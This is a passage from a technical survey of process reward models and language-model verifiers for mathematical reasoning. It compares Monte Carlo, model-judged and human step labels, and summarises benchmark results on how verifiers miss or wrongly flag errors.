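Sampling more continuations mislabels fewer right steps but more wrong ones. With 32 continuations instead of 8, the right step with a 10% success rate gets the label "wrong" only 3% of the time. But a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time gets the label "right" 81% of the time, up from 34%. Requiring at least two successes out of eight would catch more wrong steps, but it would mislabel the right step with the 10% success rate 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team tried a range of thresholds on c and got the best PRMs from the most lenient rule, which accepts a step if any continuation succeeds.

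Mistakes also accumulate over a solution. If the completer has a 50% chance from every step of a sound five-step solution, all five steps get the label "right" 98% of the time. At 10% this falls to 6%. (The second figure is somewhat pessimistic, because a completer usually becomes more likely to succeed as it receives more correct steps.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute both failures to confusing two kinds of model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, which depends only on the problem and the solution so far. A value model predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer, which also depends on which model completes it. Monte Carlo labels estimate value, so a stronger completer can change the label of the same step. Such estimates can be useful, for example for choosing which unfinished solution to continue, but they don't show where the reasoning went wrong.

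*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored a false step 88.9 out of 100. The problem is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A completer that goes on to factor 481 can still get the right answer despite this mistake.

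These failures are common. Xie and colleagues compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human ones on part of PRM800K, using seven Qwen models as completers. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps. A larger completer made little difference. Labels from the general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters matched the human labels on 61.0% of steps, and labels from the one with 32 billion matched on 63.1%.

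Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, applied Monte Carlo labelling to the solutions in ProcessBench to see where it misplaces the first error. Labels placed too early were mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, labels placed too late were mostly on problems that it usually solved, which fits the idea that a strong completer repairs errors. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the late labels were spread more evenly. On problems that the completers usually solved, misplaced labels tended to be late and close to the true error.

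### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on Monte Carlo, model-judged and human labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions by Monte Carlo estimation, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the steps of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K. They also trained a PRM on the public Math-Shepherd data. The figures are balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

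| Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between the two Qwen datasets is the cleanest, because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did better than the judge-trained PRM on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 97.1%. This matches the arithmetic above. Eight failures in a row are good evidence of an error when the completer nearly always solves the problem, but weak evidence when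 it usually fails. A PRM trained on such weak labels can learn to reject solutions merely because the problem is hard.

Training on the human labels gave the best results, with less than a third as many solutions. This comparison is less controlled because the solutions also differed. But PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so training on similar problems can't explain its lead on the two olympiad parts.

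More Monte Carlo data did not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues also trained PRMs on a larger set, with six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 problems. These scored 40.2, almost the same as the PRMs trained on 860,000 solutions, whether the labels were hard or soft. Luo and colleagues, however, had found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on their own test of individual steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. When labels are this noisy, the noise seems to matter more than whether they are hard or soft.

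### Cleaning up the labels

Other groups have tried to reduce the noise in Monte Carlo labels while keeping their cost low. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the completer's estimated success rate after a step by its estimated rate from the problem alone, and call the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. They chose this threshold after examining 1,000 human-labelled steps and finding that the completer could still reach the correct answer from some of the wrong ones.

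The ratio would help with both examples above. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time from scratch but only 3 times in 8 after the step, the ratio is 0.47 and the step counts as wrong. If it succeeds 10% of the time before and after the step, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as right. Estimating such low rates takes many samples, so the method keeps sampling from the bare problem until each completer has more than ten successes. To save computation, it starts its binary search earlier in the solution for hard problems, where first errors tend to come sooner. The team reports using 64% less computation than checking the steps in order.

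SCAN, by Ding and colleagues, uses a similar correction, dividing c by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. Monte Carlo labels tend to place the error slightly late, so SCAN applies these softened labels to the two steps before the apparent error and treats all earlier steps as correct. It labels only wrong-answer solutions to problems that the completer usually solves. Solutions to those problems that reach the right answer go into the training set as correct, without any check of their steps.

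Xie and colleagues instead have a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the successful continuations. A continuation that succeeded by correcting the step in question counts as a failure for that step. For the wrong step with 3 recoveries out of 8, the second model has to identify all three as corrections, because a single remaining success is enough for the hard label "right". With the general-purpose 7B model as completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%. They then train a PRM on the corrected labels, have it score the training steps, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a set amount. They repeat this three times, reducing that amount each time.

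The table compares the results on ProcessBench with those for human labels.

| Labels | Training solutions | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Sound solutions accepted, OlympiadBench | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Xie) | 128,000 | 12.6 | 60.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, after the judge's corrections | 128,000 | 22.5 | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| The same, after repeated training | 128,000 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
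| SCAN, one 1.5B completer | 101,000 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 59.1 |

On average, PRMs trained on the cleaned labels score as well as the PRM trained on human labels, or slightly better. The abstract of *SCAN* reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained model as a critic, so most of that gain comes from training a PRM at all. On OlympiadBench, the PRMs trained on cleaned labels still reject 40 to 55% of the correct solutions, compared with 13% for the human-label PRM. Higher scores on easier problems offset this in the average. On GSM8K, SCAN with three completers scored 80.9, nearly 13 points above the human-label PRM.

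The judge's corrections can explain only part of this pattern, because they address incorrect steps that were labeled correct. Correct steps labeled incorrect are harder to fix, since a failed continuation contains no sign that the earlier step was sound. Repeated training is meant to fix these labels, but it relies on the PRM's own scores, which may have the same bias. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, it raised the share of errors located on OlympiadBench by 13 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct solutions accepted.

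All these methods also need a known final answer. Luo and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of OmegaPRM because it rules out open-ended tasks, which have no known answer to compare against.

### Why Best-of-8 ranked the labels differently

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually judged a PRM by best-of-N sampling. Zhang and colleagues also ran this test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and each PRM chose the solution whose step scores had the highest product. This test reversed the order of the three kinds of label. The chosen answer was right 65.9% of the time when the PRM was trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels.

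Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer, so detecting a wrong step behind a right answer doesn't raise a PRM's score and may lower it. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through a flawed argument, and another reaches a wrong answer through an error that the PRM misses. If the PRM detects the flaw in the first solution, it will choose the second and fail. A model that simply predicts whether the final answer will be right is better suited to this test.

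But the reversal is small, and most of Monte Carlo's one-point lead over human labels comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 and 37.1. Without it, the lead is 0.4 points. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels came last on both Best-of-8 and ProcessBench, so Monte Carlo labels do not always do well on Best-of-8. A majority vote, which needs no PRM, scored 66.2, higher than all three PRMs. The result is stronger evidence that Best-of-8 barely separates these PRMs than that it favors Monte Carlo labels. On ProcessBench, the same three PRMs were more than 16 points apart.

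The best way to combine step scores also depended on the labels. The last step's score alone worked better than the product or minimum of all the scores for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on judge or human labels. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already takes account of the whole solution, and multiplying the scores makes little sense. Five steps at 50% would give a product of about 3%, although the solution still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer.

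### Do PRMs judge the answer instead of the steps?

Zhang and colleagues argue that many PRMs have drifted towards judging outcomes, as ORMs do. They tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Averaged over the four parts, the Math-Shepherd PRM located 13.9% of these errors, and every PRM from outside the Qwen team located less than 30%. The PRM trained on human labels located 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, whose training labels had to be supported by both a judge and a Monte Carlo estimate, located 58.1%.

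A low figure here could just mean that a PRM is bad at finding errors. A PRM shows outcome bias only if it does worse when the final answer is right than when the answer is wrong. The table compares these two cases for two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same model. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from each PRM's overall accuracy and the number of solutions in each group.

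| Training labels | Part | Errors located, wrong final answer | Errors located, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | MATH | 20.7% | 9.6% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | OlympiadBench | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | Omni-MATH | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Human (PRM800K) | MATH | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Human (PRM800K) | OlympiadBench | 37.0% | 31.7% |
| Human (PRM800K) | Omni-MATH | 30.6% | 28.2% |

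When trained on Monte Carlo labels, the PRM was at most half as likely to find an error in a solution with a right final answer as in one with a wrong answer. With human labels there was little difference, so errors in solutions with right answers are probably not much harder to find in themselves. Not every PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels has this bias. On Omni-MATH, the original Math-Shepherd PRM located only about 14% of the errors in each group, so it was weak there whether or not the final answer was right.

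Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step gets a PRM's lowest score, since that score largely decides whether best-of-N selects a solution. For four PRMs from other teams, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the responses. In a seven-step solution, a randomly placed lowest score would fall there 14% of the time. Some of these low scores are reasonable, since a solution that goes wrong early usually ends with a wrong answer. But the share was much lower for the team's own PRMs on the same responses, which suggests the other PRMs' scores depended too much on the answer.

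### Right answers paired with invalid reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and introduced flaws into the reasoning. They kept the correct final answers, so verifiers could not use them to detect the flaws. The 1,001 items are of four kinds: the problem lacks a premise that the solution uses, the steps are out of order, an essential step is missing, or the argument is circular. Verifiers graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw, even if the verifier did not locate it.

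The nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also judged solutions well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. On the spoiled solutions, o1 detected 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Sun and colleagues call the difference between solving problems and judging solutions the production-evaluation gap.

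The gap was much smaller among the study's 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws. They outperformed most of the models on the flawed solutions, but their problems all came from GSM8K, where the models did better than on MATH.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a flaw. In one item, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 and then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles, without showing the second subtraction. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but classed it as minor. Many teachers might do the same, and people were also close to chance on missing steps. Accepting a circular argument or an invented premise is a clearer failure.

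To test whether the right answer causes the leniency, Sun and colleagues took spoiled solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by 1. The models then changed their verdict in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Replacing only the model's internal activations for the answer with those for the wrong answer had a similar effect. This shows that the answer strongly influences the verdict. But changing the answer also adds a new error, because the final number no longer follows from the steps. A model that rejects the altered solution may have noticed only the new error, so the test doesn't quite show that a right answer hides the original flaw.

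Process reward models (PRMs) did no better overall than reasoning models. Sun and colleagues tested two discriminative PRMs, a generative PRM and a model that grades whole solutions, which detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected more than GPT-5 but accepted only 79.3% of the sound solutions, while every reasoning model accepted at least 90.5%. It rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions whose final answers were also wrong.

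Sun and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels may have passed the answer bias on to PRMs. If a solution skips a step or puts its steps in the wrong order, a capable completer can fill the gap and reach the right answer, so the flawed step gets the label "right". This is a conjecture, and their results allow another explanation. A discriminative PRM scores each step without access to later steps, and in this test a single score below 0.5 was enough to reject a solution, so a right final answer could not have offset a low score on an earlier step. When these PRMs passed a spoiled solution, their scores had been high from the beginning, which means they had missed the flaw itself. The solutions with wrong answers contained different errors, such as miscalculations, which may be easier to detect one step at a time than a missing premise or a gap in the argument.

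## How a reasoning model checks a solution, and how it fails

A critic's verdict depends on its prompt and on the reasoning it writes in response. Researchers have read that reasoning to work out why checks go wrong.

### One check from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues gave every critic in ProcessBench the same prompt, which asks it to review each paragraph of the solution and then give the index of the earliest error. Each paragraph is enclosed in numbered tags. The critic puts its answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can search for, and only the boxed number affects the score.

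The prompt does not define an error. The human experts knew that a missing justification counts as one, but the critic has to decide how large a gap to accept. *Hard2Verify* uses a similar prompt that adds only a request to check for mathematical correctness and logical consistency. Some disagreements with the human labels may therefore come from a different standard rather than mathematical mistakes.

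One GSM8K solution that Zheng and colleagues included is about plastic flamingos. Neighbors put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn. The next day they take back a third, paint those six white and return them, and the day after that they add 18 more pink ones. The problem asks how many more flamingos are pink than white. Step 1 correctly finds that 12 pink flamingos remain, but then adds the six white ones to the pink total and counts 18 pink and 6 white. As a result, the solution ends with 30 instead of 24. The correct label is 1, so the critic has to reject step 1 even though its first calculations are right.

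QwQ-32B-Preview's published critique of the cosine solution shows a successful check in detail. The model checks the arithmetic in paragraphs 0 and 1 and marks both as correct. At paragraph 2 it flags the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as doubtful and lists several related facts. It dismisses one of them, cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ, as "not directly applicable", although with θ = 28° this identity gives cos 208° = −cos 28°, which contradicts the solution. The model then tests the claim at 30°, which shows that it is false.

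A single counterexample refutes an identity, so the test was enough. Agreement at one angle would not have proved the identity, since both sides are 0 at 90° even though the identity is false. The model found the error without solving the problem or looking at paragraphs 3 and 4, so it did not need the final answer. It also made a small mistake, describing cos θ = cos(360° − θ) as a symmetry about 360° when it is a symmetry about 180°. This mistake did not affect the verdict and is not counted in the score.

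### Checks that end without a verdict

Many checks go less smoothly. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined four reasoning models as judges before training them to judge. They used the two olympiad parts of ProcessBench, but their main prompt asked the models to critique each step and then say only whether the solution was correct. They also tried two other formats on the two strongest models.

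| Model | What the prompt asked for | F1, OlympiadBench | No usable verdict, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes or no | 5.0 | 51.4% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes or no | 44.8 | 18.2% | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes or no | 72.8 | 13.3% | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | First wrong step, then yes or no | 77.7 | 17.0% | 76.6 |
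| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | A decision on each step | 73.3 | 14.6% | 71.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes or no | 50.6 | 7.9% | 55.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | First wrong step, then yes or no | 65.4 | 18.3% | 69.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | A decision on each step | 40.1 | 6.4% | 36.6 |

These scores measure how well a model judges whether a solution is correct, not whether it finds the first error. They are not balanced F1, because random guessing would get 50 on that measure, and Khalifa and colleagues report 39.1 for it on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH. Those figures are close to what guessing would get on ordinary F1 for recognizing correct solutions. On ordinary F1, accepting every OlympiadBench solution would score about 51, so QwQ-32B-Preview's 50.6 is poor.

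Changing a few words of the instructions raised or lowered F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. Changing the format had a much larger effect: QwQ-32B-Preview's F1 on Omni-MATH ranged from 36.6 to 69.0. Both models judged solutions best when they first had to look for a specific wrong step. A general doubt about a solution is easy to dismiss, and having to name a step may make the model follow up on that doubt.

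In one of the team's examples, the 14B model checked an olympiad geometry solution and wrote that one step felt "a bit hand-wavy" and that another lacked a full explanation. It then accepted the solution "with some reservations". By ProcessBench's standard, such a missing justification is an error.

Sometimes the model gave no verdict because it solved the problem from scratch and gave its own answer instead, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to its training as a problem solver. Other times it reasoned until it ran out of tokens or fell into a loop. For example, while checking a solution about the function f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2), QwQ-32B-Preview replaced the formula with the words "numerator" and "denominator" and began repeating the same sentence.

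In a problem asking for the value of the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + …))), the 14B model correctly found an error in the algebra in step 6. Instead of stopping, it worked out the value itself. Algebra gave √2, which is right, but a numerical calculation gave about 2.414, and the model got stuck repeatedly trying to reconcile them. The second number is the value of the first denominator, 1 + 2/√2, so the model had probably started its numerical calculation one level too deep.

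Most of the 14B model's accurate checks were under 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate checks were of all lengths, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, just below the 8,192 that the team allowed its own trained verifier. Difficulty may partly explain this pattern, since harder solutions take longer to check and are easier to misjudge. But extra thinking did not reliably help. When the team made an untrained judge recheck its work on 200 Omni-MATH problems, the judge's score fell once its reasoning passed 16,000 tokens. Brief training on examples of good checks eliminated most of the cases in which the three DeepSeek models gave no verdict.

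Missing verdicts may also explain part of QwQ-32B-Preview's gain from voting in ProcessBench. With the format closest to the ProcessBench prompt, it gave no usable verdict on 18.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions. Voting gained more than that on OlympiadBench, about 23 points, so it must have corrected some wrong verdicts too.

### Accepting flawed proofs

A clear verdict can also be wrong. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, with four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from three datasets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, which contain language models' attempts at olympiad-level problems, graded by human experts. In the two datasets graded out of 7,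 only proofs with full marks counted as correct. The tested models had to say only whether each proof was correct, and they had no reference solution or marking scheme.

Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The models differed more in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs with the same prompt gave the same verdict. The open models trailed the proprietary ones by up to 25 points, and the most consistent open model, Qwen3.5-122B, was about 7.6 points behind the least consistent proprietary model. More reasoning effort made all the models more consistent but not always more accurate, since Gemini was most accurate at low effort.

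Even the less consistent models repeated most of their mistakes. With its best prompt, Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5% and a self-consistency of 76.8% on ProofBench. If every verdict had an independent 75.5% chance of being right, three runs would agree on only

0.755³ + 0.245³ ≈ 0.445

or 44.5% of the proofs. The much higher agreement means that the model tended to go wrong on the same proofs each time, and repeating the same prompt cannot correct that.

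Changing the prompt had a large effect on every model. Naik and colleagues tested three prompts, one from the work behind each dataset: the first gives few instructions, the second requires a strict check of each step, and the third uses a marking scheme. The strict prompt cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high setting by 27.3 points. With that prompt, the models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking step by step can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

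The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average they did so 13.3 points more often than the proprietary models, but they rejected sound proofs only 1.1 points more often. Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, so accepting flawed proofs explains about nine-tenths of the average gap between the two groups.

Naik and colleagues read the reasoning behind these wrong acceptances and found two patterns in all the models. The first is repeating the flawed argument. In one case, a proof combined several inequalities in an invalid way, and gpt-oss-120b restated the combination and accepted it. A simpler, invented example is a proof that goes from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d. This step is invalid, since 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 do not give 1 < −3, but it looks like ordinary algebra. A model that copies the step into its own reasoning without trying numbers can easily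 accept it.

The second habit is silent repair. When a proof left out part of a case analysis, gpt-oss-120b made up the missing justification and then accepted the proof. Suppose a proof claims that n² + n is always even but treats only even n. A capable model can immediately fill in the odd case, and may then accept the proof even though it never covers that case. Skill at mathematics can therefore make this failure more likely.

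To counter these habits, the team had Claude Code, a programming agent, search for better prompts. It worked with 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini had described the error in each flawed proof using the reference solution and the marking scheme, and the researchers inspected 15 of its descriptions. The search produced 12 prompts. One tells the model to look for small counterexamples to every stated lemma, and another to assume that the proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. A third tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any concrete repair, so that the model catches gaps it might otherwise repair silently.

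For 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led gpt-oss-120b to the error that GPT-5 Mini had described. The strictest prompt alone did so for 108. But counting any success among 12 attempts is generous, and rejecting a proof whenever any prompt rejects it would throw out too many sound proofs. If each prompt wrongly rejected a sound proof 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the 12 would reject it 72% of the time. Some of the prompts had false rejection rates above 10%, up to 37.3%.

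The team therefore ran a second search, optimizing for balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. The specialized prompts cover issues such as how theorems are used and whether each conclusion follows. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it, which requires at least three acceptances from the specialized prompts and at least one from the general prompt.

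On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. With the ensemble, the model was more accurate than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ProofBench and roughly matched them on ProofArena. Naik and colleagues conclude that checking proofs does not require the largest models. Their results support this if the smaller model can be called 12 times per proof, since the proprietary models were tested without such an ensemble. The results also show that the smaller models' wrong verdicts often come from how they approach a proof rather than from a lack of mathematical knowledge.

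Most of these results don't measure whether a model located the error. Balanced accuracy counts the rejection of a flawed proof as correct even when the model's reason is wrong, which was common among the models in *FaithSieve*. The study compared the errors that models reported with known errors only on the 140 flawed proofs used in the first search, using another model's description of the error as the reference.

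### Rejecting valid but unfamiliar solutions

Small reasoning models can also be far too strict, even with elementary algebra. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested three of them on solutions to equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the usual solution gives 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12 and x = −6. An unfamiliar one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then reaches 4x = −24 and x = −6. Both are valid, and a program using exact arithmetic confirmed every solution's label.

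The researchers also made flawed versions of both kinds. Half of these end with a wrong answer, and the other half contain an invalid step but return to the right answer. The models had to classify the answer as right or wrong, classify the whole solution as valid or invalid, and identify the first invalid step.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted, usual form | Valid solutions accepted, unfamiliar form | First errors located, usual form | First errors located, unfamiliar form |
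|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.3% | 24.4% | 97.9% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 82.1% | 13.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 97.8% | 22.4% |

All three models rejected more than 75% of the valid unfamiliar solutions. False alarms about harmless early detours probably lowered their accuracy at locating errors too.

Caution about false roots cannot explain why gpt-oss-20b rejected so many of the unfamiliar solutions. These solutions used six kinds of detour, in equal numbers. Two kinds, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression containing x, can introduce false roots, so a careful checker might be suspicious of them even though these solutions tested every candidate root. But even if gpt-oss-20b rejected every solution of those two kinds, it must also have rejected at least 63% of the others, which used only steps like adding a term to both sides or multiplying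 by a constant.

An unusual derivation also affected how the models judged the final answer, even though they could have checked it by substituting it into the equation. When a flawed solution ended with the right answer, gpt-oss-20b accepted that answer 96.7% of the time if the solution took the usual form, but only 67.8% of the time if it was unfamiliar.

Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity. The models seem to compare a solution with a familiar pattern instead of checking each step. The same tendency could explain why smaller models accept flawed proofs, if the invalid steps look like ordinary mathematics. But linear equations are a narrow test, and the rejection rates do not carry over to natural solutions. The larger gpt-oss-120b accepted 83% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, even though those solutions vary widely in form.

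After training on 4,000 examples with explanations, Phi-4-Reasoning gave the correct index for 93.7% of the unfamiliar solutions, counting both flawed and valid ones, up from 19.8%. The training used the same six kinds of detour as the test, so the model may have learned six more patterns rather than a general way of checking steps.

The study also reports that a vote among seven answers often made the untrained models worse, which would fit the idea that voting reinforces a consistent mistake. This evidence is less convincing because gpt-oss-20b's voting results often contradict themselves. On valid unfamiliar solutions, its votes found no invalid step in 95.8% of cases but classified the solution as valid in only 18.6%, so most of these solutions were classified as invalid even though no step was. This suggests a problem with how the votes were combined or how a program read the answers.

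### Separating where an error shows from where it began

A critic that correctly rejects a solution may still name a step after the first error, because it may not detect the error until its consequences appear. For example, a critic that accepts the false identity in the cosine solution may not detect a problem until the end, where n = 28 gives a positive cosine although cos 208° is negative. It would then name step 4 instead of step 2.

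Wang and colleagues designed a method called PRO to trace such failures back to their source. A language model checks each block of reasoning in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the block follows from the problem and the earlier blocks, and the outgoing check tests whether it is a valid basis for the next block. If a block passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again.

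The model starts from the first failure that remains and proposes up to five blocks where the error may have begun. It rewrites each block and tests whether the new version fits what comes before and after. It then uses the results to choose the most likely source of the error.

In an example from medicine, a solution about a boy with type 1 diabetes contains an unsupported causal claim in step 2, continues with plausible statements about the immune system, and in step 5 refers to beta cells that produce furosemide, a drug, instead of insulin. GoV, an earlier method that checks blocks only against what precedes them, identified step 5 as the first error, while PRO identified step 2.

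However, PRO was hardly better than GoV on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The table gives each method's balanced F1, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | One pass over the whole solution | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.1 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.4 | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 |

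With only 400 solutions, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over a single pass came from checking the solution in blocks, which GoV also does. Grade-school solutions are short, so an error can affect only a few later steps before it becomes noticeable.

PRO had a clearer advantage on 450 medical solutions, half of which contained an inserted error. It located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors than GoV, depending on the model, but accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the sound solutions.

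Looking ahead can also mislead a verifier. When a sound step comes just before a wrong one, the outgoing check may fail at the sound step because the two steps do not fit together. Wang and colleagues' full method scored 79.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the GSM8K problems. Without the final comparison of possible error sources, the two-way checks scored 57.8, which was lower than the 68.6 of a version with no outgoing check, no splitting and no comparison. Three of the four models in these tests were not reasoning models, so the gains may be smaller for a critic that already looks back over earlier steps in its chain of thought.

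## Kinds of error and which ones are missed

A verifier may catch wrong arithmetic but pass a missing argument, and a single score hides the difference. ProcessBench can't separate the two, because its labels give the place of an error but not its kind. The instructions to its annotators did name four typical kinds, which these invented examples illustrate:

- Mathematical errors are wrong calculations or algebra, such as expanding (x + 3)² to x² + 9.
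- Logical errors are deductions that don't follow, such as concluding that n is a multiple of 4 because n is even.
- Conceptual errors misapply an idea, such as counting the two-person committees from five people as 5 × 4 = 20. The order of the members doesn't matter, so there are only 10.
- Completeness errors leave out a condition or justification that the solution needs, such as dividing x² = 3x by x to get x = 3. The division is valid only if x isn't 0, and 0 is also a solution.

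Zheng and colleagues didn't label errors by kind because they considered classifying them intractable. The division by x in the last example, for instance, could be a wrong algebraic manipulation, an unwarranted assumption that x isn't 0, or a missing case, and a reader can't tell which from the written solution.

### How PRMBench works

One way around this difficulty is to choose the kind of error first and then put it into a correct solution. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include a specified kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved more than 92% of the changes. The solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are flawed. The verifier has to judge every step instead of naming the first error.

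The benchmark has three dimensions. Simplicity covers redundant steps, soundness covers false or contradictory statements, and sensitivity covers attention to details such as missing conditions. Sensitivity also includes 165 correct alternative solutions, which test whether a verifier accepts an unfamiliar method.

The score, called PRMScore, is a macro F1, the average of the F1 values for sound and flawed steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, had an F1 of 89.7 for sound steps and 47.8 for flawed ones, which average to 68.8, the best result in the paper. o1-mini also scored 68.8, but Song and colleagues ran it on only 394 items to save money. The best PRM scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8 on a sample of 450.

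| Dimension | Subtype | What the solution contains | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 80.2 | 68.5 | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to its starting point | 81.7 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts a known fact | 84.8 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |
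| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 71.3 | 67.7 | 71.1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false statement in a confident tone | 86.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 78.6 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
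| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A true statement, subtly altered | 82.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
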